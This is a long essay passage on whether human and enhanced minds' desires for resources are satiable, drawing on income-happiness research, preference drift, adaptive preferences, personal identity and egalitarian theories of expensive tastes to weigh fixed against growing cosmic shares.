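Researchers have also compared how happy people are at different incomes. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000 a year. They relied on yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt. They gave 1,725,994 answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109). Each doubling of income was therefore associated with the same small gain in happiness, about 8% of a standard deviation.

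Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with Barbara Mellers as a facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found that happiness levelled off at an income of about $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. They suggest that money can't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or depression. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest 30%, it seemed to rise faster above $100,000 than below, though the evidence for this was weaker.

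All these effects are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was a weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, points out that the joint paper only looked for a change at $100,000, the 2010 study's threshold adjusted for inflation. He instead estimated the threshold from the data and found it between $175,000 and $250,000. Above that, happiness did not rise further with income for either happy or unhappy people. However, only three income bands lie above his threshold, and they contain slightly more than 9% of the sample. Bennedsen also assumes exactly one threshold, and he thinks the question needs more research.

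Larger surveys conflict too. Jebb and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, analysed answers from more than 1.7 million people and found that life evaluations stopped improving at an income of about $95,000 a year, and emotional well-being at $60,000 to $75,000. In some regions, life evaluations fell at higher incomes. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found no income at which well-being stopped rising.

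The format of the survey questions may explain part of the conflict. Killingsworth notes that in both studies that found an emotional plateau near $75,000, even among the poorest people, over 70% of answers were at the top of the yes-or-no scale. Richer people could hardly have scored much higher, however happy they were. This criticism doesn't apply to the $95,000 figure, which comes from people's evaluations of their lives as a whole. Turning points came at higher incomes in richer regions, which would be odd if a fixed set of human needs determined them.

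Killingsworth has since compared his original sample with two much richer groups from earlier studies, millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, according to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine. The wealthy groups had about 2,200 members, according to Money. CBS News gives their assets as $3 million to $7.9 million, which must describe the millionaires. On average, people with low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

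These comparisons don't show that the money caused the satisfaction, and nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment. Extra wealth also seems to matter less among millionaires. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 of them for *The Happiness of Millionaires*. Those with more money were only modestly happier, and only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other. Those who had earned their wealth were also moderately happier than those who had inherited it. This matters for a fixed share because its owner would receive it as a gift.

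An experiment gives better evidence about cause. Startup Daily describes a 2022 study in which 200 people in seven countries were chosen at random to receive $10,000 each. The gains in happiness were three times as large in poorer countries as in richer ones, but were still detectable among people with household incomes of up to $123,000. The recipients gave away more than two-thirds of the money, so some of the benefit may have come from giving rather than from having more money.

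Money can also improve one part of life while another gets worse. Akkiraju and Rao (2025), in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, found from the answers of 2.05 million American adults that stress became less common as household income rose to about $63,000, then more common above it. Some of the apparent benefit of income may come from rank. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, found that in 80% of 109 countries, well-being was more closely associated with people's income rank within their country than with their absolute income.

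None of these surveys could detect an insatiable desire for happiness, because their scales have a maximum. Suppose someone with a household income of $250,000 scores 65 out of 100, and each 17-fold increase in income adds five points, as it does between $15,000 and $250,000. She would reach 100 at about $90 trillion a year, which is somewhat less than the whole world now produces and tiny compared with a cosmic share. Her happiness would have to level off by then, unless she had come to expect more from a moment before calling it "very good", in which case a score of 65 would no longer mean what it means now.

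### How far wants rise when incomes rise

The economist Bernard van Praag studied such changes in standards by asking people in surveys what household income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good. In *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept* (1988), he reports that people with higher incomes gave higher figures for every label, an effect he named preference drift. On average, someone whose income was 10% higher gave figures about 6% higher.

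Van Praag looked at the sums of money that about 500 Americans attached to six labels, such as "good", and adjusted for each person's average and spread. The labels then fell at nearly the same positions for everyone, which suggests that rich and poor people use the words similarly and disagree mainly about the sums.

The formula need = a × incomeᵇ relates the income a person would call good (need) to the income they have. If b is 0, need doesn't depend on income, and if b is 1, need rises in proportion to income. Van Praag's estimates of b average 0.6.

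Suppose a person earns $50,000 and would call $100,000 good. She gets it, and revises her answer. With b at 0.6, she now wants about $152,000, then $195,000, then $226,000. Each increase is smaller than the last, and her target approaches $283,000, where what she has and what she calls good are the same. In general, when b is below 1, wants settle at a multiplied by itself 1/(1 − b) times, or a^(1/(1−b)). For this person, the result depends on b as follows:

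| b | Income at which her wants settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 |
| 0.6 | $283,000 |
| 0.8 | $1.6 million |
| 0.9 | $51 million |
| 0.99 | $6 × 10³⁴ |
| 1 | Never, because she always wants twice what she has |
| More than 1 | Never, and the gap keeps widening |

Moderate drift is therefore compatible with satiable desires. If a person's need for energy followed the same rule and she began by wanting twice as much as she had, b would have to be above 0.99 for her to end up wanting more than an equal share of the reachable starlight. If she began by wanting ten times as much, b would have to be above 0.97. Van Praag's 0.6 is well below both.

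This result is uncertain, partly because Van Praag mostly compared different people at one time and did not follow individuals as they became rich. Some people may have high incomes because they always wanted more, in which case 0.6 overstates how much income changes a person's standards. Standards may also keep rising for decades after a raise, which would make 0.6 too low. Nobody knows whether b stays constant at incomes a billion times as large.

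The constant a may also rise. With b at 0.6, anything that makes a person want ten times as much at every level of income raises the point where her wants settle about 316-fold. If cognitive enhancement kept doing this, her wants would never settle, even with b unchanged. They would pass an equal share once a had increased roughly ten trillion times. If her mind grew by 2% a year and a grew with it, that would take about 1,500 years.

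People's standards also depend on what others have. If a person's need rises with her own income to the power 0.6 and with average income to the power 0.4, her wants still settle when she alone becomes richer. But when everyone becomes richer together, need rises in proportion to income, and nobody's wants ever settle. The 0.4 is only an illustration, but fixed shares would enrich everyone at once, so an estimate based on differences between individuals may be too optimistic.

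### Adaptation to what people already have

Preference drift means that a raise looks better before a person gets it than afterwards. In *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (2004), van Praag describes someone who judges a coming raise by her present standards, enjoys it at first, and is then somewhat disappointed as her standards rise. In his model, she keeps a fraction 1 − b of the expected gain in satisfaction, which is 40% when b is 0.6.

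This resembles the hedonic treadmill, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell's term for people's tendency to get used to better circumstances and return to roughly their former level of happiness. Brickman and Campbell leaned towards complete adaptation, which corresponds to a b of 1. Van Praag could not confirm this and found a b of about 0.5 or 0.6. The most often cited evidence for complete adaptation to windfalls is also thin, since it comes from 22 lottery winners who were questioned only once.

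If people adapted completely to every increase in resources, a person with a fixed share might always want more, but getting more would never leave her lastingly better off. Her desire would have no limit, yet it would not meet the definition of an insatiable desire, because more resources would not bring her substantially more satisfaction. Giving her a larger share for the sake of her happiness would be pointless, though she would still ask for one and might still fight for it. Partial adaptation, which has better support, leaves some lasting benefit from each increase.

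In earlier work, Van Praag also estimated how much weight people of different ages give to past, present and expected income when they judge their incomes. Past income gets about 72% of the weight at age 20, none at 50 and 46% at 70. Future income gets 30% at 50. At each age the weights centre on a time within about a year and a half of the present. If this held for someone a million years old, she would compare her income with that of the last few years or the next few, and how poor she had been in her first century would make little difference. A steady income might then suit her well, provided she didn't expect it to rise.

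### What a longer future does to people's preferences

Older people seem easier to satisfy. In the lottery survey, younger people were more likely to choose $100 billion, although the pattern was weaker in less developed countries. Older people have lived longer and also have less time left, and either difference could explain this pattern. Someone who had lived for ten thousand years and could expect to live many more would share only the first, so the pattern doesn't show that they would be content.

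Helene Fung, Laura Carstensen and Amy Lutz separated the effect of age from that of expected time left to live in *Influence of Time on Social Preferences* (1999). They asked people in the United States and Hong Kong to imagine having half an hour to spend with a close relative, a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have much in common, or the author of a book they had just read. Older people tended to choose the relative, while younger people had no such clear preference. The researchers also asked participants to imagine that a doctor had told them about a medical advance that would give them 20 more years of life in reasonably good health. Older people then favoured the relative less strongly, and their choices were much closer to those of younger people.

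Carstensen's explanation is that people who expect to have plenty of time spend it on learning and meeting new people, which may benefit them later, while people who expect to have little time prefer what is already meaningful to them. If so, some of the contentment of old age comes from the prospect of death, and indefinitely long life would remove that contentment. A 10,000-year-old who expected to live another 10,000 years might be as interested in new things as a student is.

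That doesn't mean she would want many resources, since meeting a stranger takes no more of them than meeting a sister. The participants also gave a quick answer about whom to spend half an hour with, after imagining 20 extra years of life, not millions. The experiment is better evidence that the time people expect to have left changes what they want than that it changes how much they want.

### Whether extra years lose their value as extra consumption does

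The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that rich societies spend a growing share of their income on health because extra consumption within a year soon loses its appeal, while extra years in which to consume do not. A third car adds little to the life of someone with two, so as people become richer they should spend a larger share of their money on staying alive.

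In the simplest version of their model, the value of a life is its length multiplied by the satisfaction of each year. Suppose a year's satisfaction is 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. A year at today's level is then worth 4. Doubling consumption raises this to 4.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 5. Doubling the length of life doubles its total value. A person whose satisfaction follows this formula would rather live 26% longer at her present standard of living than have unlimited wealth for her present lifespan.

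The best ratio of health spending to other consumption is the percentage by which 1% more health spending lengthens life, divided by the percentage by which 1% more consumption improves a year of life. In the example, 1% more consumption improves a year by about 0.25% at today's level, but by about 0.02% when consumption is ten times as high. If health spending remained equally effective, the ratio should rise about twelvefold. Using more realistic figures, Hall and Jones conclude that the best share of American income to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century, up from about 15% in 2000. Actual spending has mostly been around 17 or 18% since 2010, but they were calculating what people should want to spend, not predicting what governments and insurers would allow.

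If Hall and Jones are right, people with cosmic shares would spend nearly everything on living longer. They would want only a limited amount in any one year but would always want more years, so they would use up their shares in proportion to how long they lived. But the model assumes that a person's thousandth healthy year is worth as much to her as her fiftieth. Hall and Jones take this assumption from the standard way of adding up satisfaction over a life, and their data come from people who live for about eighty years. In Williams's example, Elina Makropulos no longer wants to go on living after three hundred years, so the assumption would be false for her.

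When asked, most people say they want little extra life. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people in many countries to describe their ideal lives. As ZME Science reports, participants wanted to live to about 90 on average, and rated their ideal level of most personal qualities at 70 to 80% of the maximum. When participants imagined taking a magic pill that would keep them young forever, their median ideal lifespan was still only 120 years.

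This seems to contradict Hall and Jones, but the two results may measure different things. Economists estimate the value of life from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying soon. A woman of 30 who says she would like to die at 120 is guessing what she will want 90 years later. If she is in perfect health at 119, she may well pay a great deal for another year. If she does the same every year after that, her stated limit is a poor guide to how much life she will end up wanting.

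The same caution applies to Hornsey and colleagues' finding that the median ideal IQ was about 130. That is clever but well short of genius, so few people today seem to want vastly greater intelligence. Van Praag showed that the income a person considers good rises with the income they have. Nobody has yet measured whether the ideal level of intelligence rises in the same way and, if it does, whether its b is closer to 0.6 or to 1.

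## Whether people could choose to keep their desires modest

Enhanced people might have some control over how fast their desires grow and whether those desires stay satiable. Someone whose mind runs on a computer could perhaps edit her desires, just as she might edit her memory or change how fast her mind runs.

The hopeful argument is that unsatisfied desires are unpleasant, so people who can choose their tastes will avoid the ones that are hard to satisfy. Someone who longs for a planet of her own may be disappointed, but a person who likes proving theorems or writing poetry with her friends can do so for a very long time on very little energy. People who create new minds could also give them tastes that take few resources to satisfy.

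On the bounded curve, r/(k + r), a person who edits her desires to divide k by some factor gains as much satisfaction as if she had multiplied her share, r, by that factor. If her share leaves her half satisfied, she would become 99% satisfied by either having 99 times as much or dividing her k by 99.

However, a single cut in desires does little for someone whose needs keep growing by 2% a year. If she first made her needs a thousand times smaller, an equal share of the reachable galaxies would last her about 5,630 years instead of 5,283. So she would have to edit her wish to keep growing.

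People who could choose to keep their desires modest may not want to. They decide which desires to change by consulting the desires they already have, and most desires are for something other than satisfaction. A mother with a sick child wouldn't take a pill that ended her worry by ending her love. Someone who wants to understand ever deeper mathematics might likewise refuse to become a person who is happy with arithmetic. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, notes that agents who choose actions for their consequences have a strong incentive to preserve their goals. The argument that people would choose modest desires is therefore much stronger for tastes they would be glad to lose, such as a craving for rare wine, than for ambitions they are proud of.

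### Peer and the table legs

Peer, the table-leg carver whom Yudkowsky found horrifying, shows how far such editing could go. When he first appears in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), he is climbing down an endless skyscraper. He has removed his need for food, sleep, sex, company and even a change of scenery, and he finds the descent pure joy. A program called an exoself, which can adjust any part of his simulated brain, keeps him that way.

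Thousands of years later, the exoself gives him a new passion at random every few decades. Before the table legs, he studied the human brain for 67 years, wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and made discoveries in group theory, in that order. Each pursuit satisfied him completely while it lasted.

Peer tells his partner, Kate, that he can't run out of interests. At worst, he could contemplate the number one for a hundred years, then the number two, and so on, expanding his mind whenever the numbers got too big for it. He means this as a joke, but living this way would need very few resources. After a trillion years he would have reached ten billion, a number that takes only 34 bits to write down.

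Yudkowsky complains in *Complex Novelty* that carving table legs is not worthy of a human-level intelligence, and that Peer might as well have made himself enjoy tic-tac-toe. He grants that Peer is satisfied but objects to the kind of life Peer leads. If Yudkowsky is right, a person could edit herself until her share of the cosmos met all her desires and still have a much worse life than she could have had. Those who divide the cosmos would then have to ask both whether people want more and what their lives are like.

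Some readers defended Peer. One pointed out that he hadn't run out of better things to do, since the exoself picks his tasks at random and the table legs happened to follow more complex work. Another asked for respect for the pleasure of making things, whether or not they teach us anything. Kate criticizes Peer for finding everything equally fulfilling. She wants him to set the parameters more carefully, and to let himself get bored and move on. He replies that her frequent dissatisfaction is as deliberate and arbitrary as his contentment, because she could edit it away.

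Peer's history also suggests that modest desires needn't be trivial. Group theory and comic opera probably took no more computing power than the lathe. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's standards could set her exoself to choose only worthwhile pursuits and still use little computing power, at least until she ran out of pursuits that a mind of her size could manage. Peer objects that a narrower list would make him repeat himself sooner.

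Kate is harder to satisfy than Peer. They are stowaways in a simulated universe that never stops growing, so they can never use up their tiny part of it. But Kate envies the official inhabitants, whose world will always be bigger and faster than hers. Peer thinks she should have erased this "archaic" human value. If everyone removed the wish to be ahead, the problem of rank would disappear, and with it the main objection to the view that desires stay satiable. But a person who cares about her rank may see removing that wish as surrender, especially if her rivals keep theirs.

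### The fox and the grapes

A person who trims her desires to fit her share may be like the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) calls a desire that has adjusted in this way to what is available an adaptive preference. In the book's title chapter (reissued in 2016), he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just division if the division itself shaped those wants. The fox thinks he loses nothing when someone else gets the grapes, but only because he expected to go without.

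Editing desires makes this problem much worse. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton explains that if people's desires could adapt without limit, any outcome would satisfy them, so we could no longer decide what to do by aiming to satisfy desires. People who can edit themselves to be content with a billion stars could also make themselves content with one star, or with a single table leg, so their contentment afterwards isn't evidence that a billion was the right number.

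Yet it can be wise to want less. Holton thinks that a Stoic or Buddhist who sets out to want only what the world provides may be perfectly rational. Elster calls this character planning and observes that it tends to make people value what they have more highly. When people form adaptive preferences, they tend instead to disparage what they can't have, as Aesop's fox does with the grapes, and to give up more than their circumstances require.

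Philosophers disagree about what separates character planning from sour grapes. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. On this view, someone who no longer wants a larger mind, but still admires larger minds for the same reasons she used to want one, has sour grapes, because she has changed her desire without changing her reasons.

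Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that adaptive preferences are bad because their true explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has them. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Being unconscious can't be what makes a change bad, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without a conscious decision. A person who edits her desire for a galaxy, knowing that she does it because her share is too small, passes Colburn's test, but someone whose exoself quietly lowers her ambitions so that she won't complain fails it.

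A person can approve of her edited desires for bad reasons. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If she could edit herself, she would remove the reluctance, though it may be the healthier part of her. In a society that taught everyone to be ashamed of wanting more than their share, many people would sincerely choose to be modest for similarly bad reasons.

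Editing one's desires to be more modest, even openly and after careful thought, doesn't make a small share fair. Colburn mentions, for a different purpose, a constantly hungry person who deliberately learns to like cheap food so that she can eat more. Her plan is sensible, but it doesn't excuse her neighbours if they let her go hungry.

One way to tell whether a person limited her desires out of wisdom or resignation is to ask whether she would have made the same edit if her share of resources had been unlimited. This is a better test than offering her more, because after a permanent edit she would refuse the larger share whatever her original motive. Peer passes the test, since his resources never run out. His life may be trivial, but he isn't resigned to it. Someone who gives up her hope of understanding physics on the day she learns the size of her share is probably resigned.

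Elster also came to doubt how far people can design their own characters. Some states are hard to reach by trying for them. Insomniacs who try to sleep often stay awake, and nobody becomes spontaneous by making an effort. Technology would remove many of these obstacles. An exoself, for example, could put an insomniac to sleep at once. It is less clear that technology could make someone spontaneous on purpose, because planning to be spontaneous seems to defeat the aim.

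### Whether a promise to stay modest would last

A person might accept a fixed share and promise never to ask for more, then reject the promise ten thousand years later, when she has a larger mind and different interests. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. She has no reliable way to bind her future self, so others have reason to doubt her promise from the start.

Over a very long life, even a small yearly risk of abandoning a promise to keep one's desires modest becomes serious. If a person has a one in 10,000 chance of abandoning the promise each year, she has a 99% chance of keeping it for a century, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of keeping it for 100,000 years. To be 99% sure of keeping it for a billion years, she would need a yearly risk of about one in 100 billion.

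She might also deny that the promise was ever hers. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) considers the view that being the same person over time consists only in bodily and psychological continuity. When psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits are weak, Parfit suggests, we can speak of a "later self" almost as if it were another person. He thinks this view makes it more plausible that the later self is not bound by the earlier one's promises. Williams raised a different question about radical changes of character, which was whether we have reason to want a future that includes them.

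Parfit also notices an asymmetry in promises. If I promise to help you and all your later selves, no change in you will cancel that promise. But if I promise that all my later selves will help you, you may fairly reply that I can bind only my present self. For shares, this means changes in a person would weaken her promise to stay modest but not her neighbours' promise to leave her share alone. Her neighbours will change too, however, and their later selves could also claim to be released from their promise.

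Parfit describes a young Russian of the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married and that her husband can't release her from her promise.

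A person could keep her desires modest in the same way, by giving someone else a veto over any later request she makes for a larger share. But the case for enforcing the veto is weaker than the case for keeping a promise never to give a friend cigarettes. You can ignore the friend's later pleas because addiction clouds his judgement. An enhanced person's judgement would probably be better than it was when she granted the veto, and she might say that she hadn't understood then what she was giving up.

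A good reply to her, though, is that if she is too different from the person who made the promise to be bound by it, she needs to explain why she still owns that person's share. Parfit allows that later selves might inherit commitments, as we might inherit our parents'. An heir who takes the estate can't usually refuse to pay its debts. Parfit also stresses that his view of identity makes certain moral claims more plausible without strictly implying them, so a person who accepts it could still hold that promises bind later selves.

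Technology might keep people's desires modest where morality can't. Peer made his interest in Kate one of the few things his exoself may not change, and he leaves his workshop to see her after nearly ten years apart. A wish to live modestly could be protected in the same way. But *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes how, by the end of the novel, Peer has become an endless series of people connected by only the faintest memory, and has stopped pretending that one real person endures through the changes. Tomasik thinks it would also be very difficult to preserve goals in complicated real systems.

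Other people would also need to check that the edit was real. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites a 2015 contest as a reason to be wary of machines that rivals might build together to enforce their agreements. The contest asked programmers to hide a cheat in innocent-looking code for inspecting nuclear weapons. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead. A mind is far more complicated than an inspection program, so someone who claimed to have edited out her ambition might be hard to believe.

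### Changes that nobody chooses

Desires may also change without anyone deciding that they should. Hanson points out that human values have already changed dramatically. According to the summary of his view in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he attributes this more to competition, chance, and economic and technological change than to careful reflection, and he expects future humans' values to differ greatly from ours too.

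Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply value having more descendants. Evolution favours creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants, and humans have a jumble of desires that only roughly add up to this. In varied and changing environments, he argues, a mind that knew it wanted descendants and planned accordingly would do better than one that relied on the jumble. A strong government that controlled who could reproduce would not prevent this shift in values, because evolution would then favour those who were good at winning the government's approval.

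If Hanson is right, future minds would have an insatiable desire for descendants. In *More On Evolved Values* he partly changes his mind. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose stated values serve more to make a good impression than to guide decisions. Minds might then want descendants without being aware of it, which would make even a sincere promise to stay modest harder to rely on.

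Still, Hanson's prediction is about which kinds of mind become common, and it doesn't imply that any particular person's desires will grow. Suppose one person in a million belongs to a lineage that grows by 0.1% a year, while the rest of the population stays constant. After about 14,000 years the lineage makes up half the population, but the others are as numerous and contented as before. Hanson says people who are content with what they have must accept becoming a declining fraction of the future, and many of them might accept that happily.

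People who compete for resources may not want them for themselves. A person with simple tastes who cared about the distant future might gather as many stars as her most ambitious rival, to protect her friends or to keep the rival from taking over, and so look insatiable to an observer.

Schwitzgebel is more worried about what would happen to people who are content. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* he argues against Bostrom's picture of a world where people can instantly have almost anything they want. Evolution occurs whenever inherited traits affect the number of descendants. Once a single AI system can copy itself faster than its copies die, its numbers grow exponentially. Expansion into space can't keep up with that growth for long, and crowding would be worst near the starting point. If someone wanted to turn a mountain into candy, ten thousand other superintelligences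 would have different plans for it.

This argument is about scarcity, so it would hold even if all those minds had satiable desires. Ten thousand minds could fight over one mountain even if each wanted only that mountain. The danger for a person with a fixed share is that others will take it, not that she will come to want more. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that the competition must be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He only guesses that a world without such competition would be unstable.

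Whether selection would displace modest people depends on how well they could defend what they have. Assadi argues that competition might not determine the future if there were a world government, strong cooperation between rival powers, or weapons that made defence much easier than attack. Hanson agrees that a government covering the whole civilisation could stop evolution, but he expects such a civilisation to decay slowly and doesn't think stopping evolution is worth that. Long life might also help. Assadi notes that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, so leaders who never aged could keep their values in force for much longer.

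Competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen, as Assadi illustrates with the history of farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Assadi thinks competition could also change what people value, though the farming example doesn't show that it makes individuals want more. People now get sharply diminishing returns from wealth, but he points out that this is a fact about present human psychology and may not last. If competition changed that psychology before anyone agreed on how to divide the cosmos, the people making the agreement would have different desires from ours, and a share that seems enormous to us might seem small to them.

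## Arguments for fixed shares and for shares that grow with desires

Should people whose desires grow enormously get more resources than people whose desires stay modest? Philosophers have long argued about a version of this question, using examples such as a taste for champagne. They call a desire an expensive taste if it takes more resources than usual to reach a given level of satisfaction. A person who has enlarged her mind until a billion stars no longer satisfy her has an expensive taste in this sense.

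### The case for fixed shares

In *What Is Equality?*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, and the others are a playboy with expensive tastes, a would-be politician, a poet with simple needs and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he must leave the playboy far more than the poet. If he wants them to have equal resources and they are already about equally rich, he may divide the estate equally. Dworkin thinks the blind child has a fair claim to extra money and the playboy does not, and he places the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between. Someone who wants a larger mind so that she can understand more physics seems closest to the sculptor.

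Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret and then cannot be as satisfied as everyone else without them. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), the philosopher G. A. Cohen reports Dworkin's answer that Louis is asking for more than his fair share. Keeping everyone equally satisfied would mean paying for Louis's new taste with money from people who had never acquired one.

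At a larger scale this could cost the others nearly everything. Suppose that ten people divide 10,000 units of resources, that their satisfaction follows the bounded curve, and that one unit would leave each of them half satisfied. With 1,000 units each, they are all 99.9% satisfied. Then one of them enlarges her mind until it takes 1,000 units to leave her half satisfied, and later a million:

| Amount that leaves her half satisfied | Rule | Her part of the total | Her satisfaction | Satisfaction of each other person |
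|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | Fixed shares | 10% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 units | Equal satisfaction | 99.1% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 1,000,000 units | Fixed shares | 10% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 units | Equal satisfaction | 99.999% | 1% | 1% |

After the first enlargement of her desires, keeping everyone equally satisfied helps her a lot and lowers each of the others' satisfaction by nine percentage points. After the second, it raises her satisfaction only from 0.1% to 1%, and the other nine people drop to 1% as well.

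Such a rule could also make existing privileges permanent. Prospect's review of Dworkin's later book *Sovereign Virtue* cites Amartya Sen's point that men generally grow up expecting more from life than women do. Men therefore need more resources to reach a given level of satisfaction, so a rule based on satisfaction would give them more. Van Praag's preference drift suggests the same would happen with wealth, because people who were already rich when humanity divided the cosmos would be used to having more.

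Dworkin also denies that people are worse off merely because they can imagine something much better. He describes Jack and Jill, who have equal resources and enjoy their lives about equally. Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could solve the riddle of the origin of the universe, so he thinks his present life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill thinks nobody can solve it, and she has no comparable dream. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer anything from Jill to Jack. An enlarged person who complained that ten galaxies would make her life far better would be in Jack's position. But Jack enjoys his life about as much as Jill enjoys hers, so the example doesn't settle what others would owe to someone whose larger mind made her miserable on her present share.

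Dworkin accepts that people's reasonable regrets about what they lack matter. But he argues that nobody can reasonably regret lacking an unfairly large share, so we need to know which shares are fair before we can say whose regrets are reasonable. If he is right, an enlarged person can't prove that her share is too small by citing her regret about its size. Cohen replies that the theory of fair shares could itself be about welfare, for example by defining shares as fair when they give everyone an equal opportunity to live well.

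### Tastes that people could not help

Cohen would also refuse to pay for Louis's claret, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste. He compares Fred, who loves fishing, with Paul, who loves photography and hates fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography is expensive, so only Fred can afford to do what he loves. Cohen thinks others should subsidise Paul's photography because Paul never chose these preferences. He thinks the same about people who feel the cold so badly that they need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else. His underlying idea is that nobody should be worse off because of bad luck they could not have avoided.

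Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treats as handicaps. Cohen finds this exception too narrow, because someone with an expensive taste in music is usually glad to have it and only sorry that it costs so much. Someone with an enhanced mind might feel the same way about their curiosity.

Richard Arneson reaches a similar view in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). He argues that biology and upbringing shape our preferences, so we are at most partly responsible for them. In one of his examples, the government subsidises two poor tribes that are alike except that one uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other uses a cactus liquor. If the price of peyote rose sharply, the first tribe could reasonably ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

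The best argument for letting shares grow is that a division that is fair when people make it can become unfair later if some people's needs grow through no choice of their own. But neither philosopher wants shares to grow with every desire. In Arneson's version, people should start adult life with equally good prospects, and later differences are fair if they result from people's own choices. An essay in Boston Review describes a parent with three children, one of whom wants to climb Everest, perhaps many times, while another needs an 18th-century violin. If all three had equal opportunities while they were forming their plans, an equal division of the estate can be fair even though it won't pay for each plan equally well. Equal opportunity for welfare can therefore support fixed shares, at least for people who chose to become harder to satisfy.

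### Whether anyone could help outgrowing a share

Someone who deliberately enlarges her mind resembles Louis, except that she may not have known what she would want afterwards. Cohen treats genuine choice as a matter of degree, and says that the more relevant information a person had, the less reason she has to complain. By this standard, the first person to enlarge her mind a thousandfold would have some claim to help if her new desires turned out to be very expensive. By her tenth enlargement she would know what to expect, so her claim would be weaker, as would the claim of anyone who had talked to her before enlarging their own mind.

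Arneson would deny compensation to a person who chooses a more expensive preference, but only if the new preference is not "cognitively superior" to the one it replaces, meaning closer to what she would want with full information and no errors in reasoning. A larger mind's preferences might well be superior in this sense. However, Arneson also argues that if someone correctly regards her new values as better, we need not count her as worse off just because they are harder to satisfy. So a person who gave up easy contentment for difficult physics might be less satisfied than before without being owed compensation.

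Dworkin's theory is even less favourable to her. According to a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), he wants shares to reflect people's ambitions but not differences in their natural endowments. Cohen explains that Dworkin counts mental powers as resources and would compensate people who have less of them. On this view, a person with an enormous mind already has more resources than others, so any extra matter and energy would go to the people whose minds stayed small.

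A person might also enlarge her mind only because everyone else had. Dworkin says nobody can reasonably regret lacking supernatural powers or the lifespan of Methuselah, but people can reasonably regret lacking the powers and lifespan that most people have. If nearly everyone came to live for ten thousand years, a person who could afford only eighty would have good reason to complain. That supports a claim to keep up with the average, but it doesn't require shares that grow with desires. If everyone's needs grow at the same rate, an equal division stays equal, and a finite endowment contains nothing extra to distribute.

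The claim to a larger share is strongest if a person has to grow to go on living. Suppose Yudkowsky is right that nobody can bear to stay at one level of intelligence forever, or suppose a very old person needs more memory to avoid losing her past. Her need then looks less like a taste for claret than like kidney failure, which Cohen mentions as a case where people need more than others through no fault of their own. Cohen would ask whether she could have avoided the need and whether she could overcome it now. If she could cheaply edit her desires, others might owe her only the cost of the edit.

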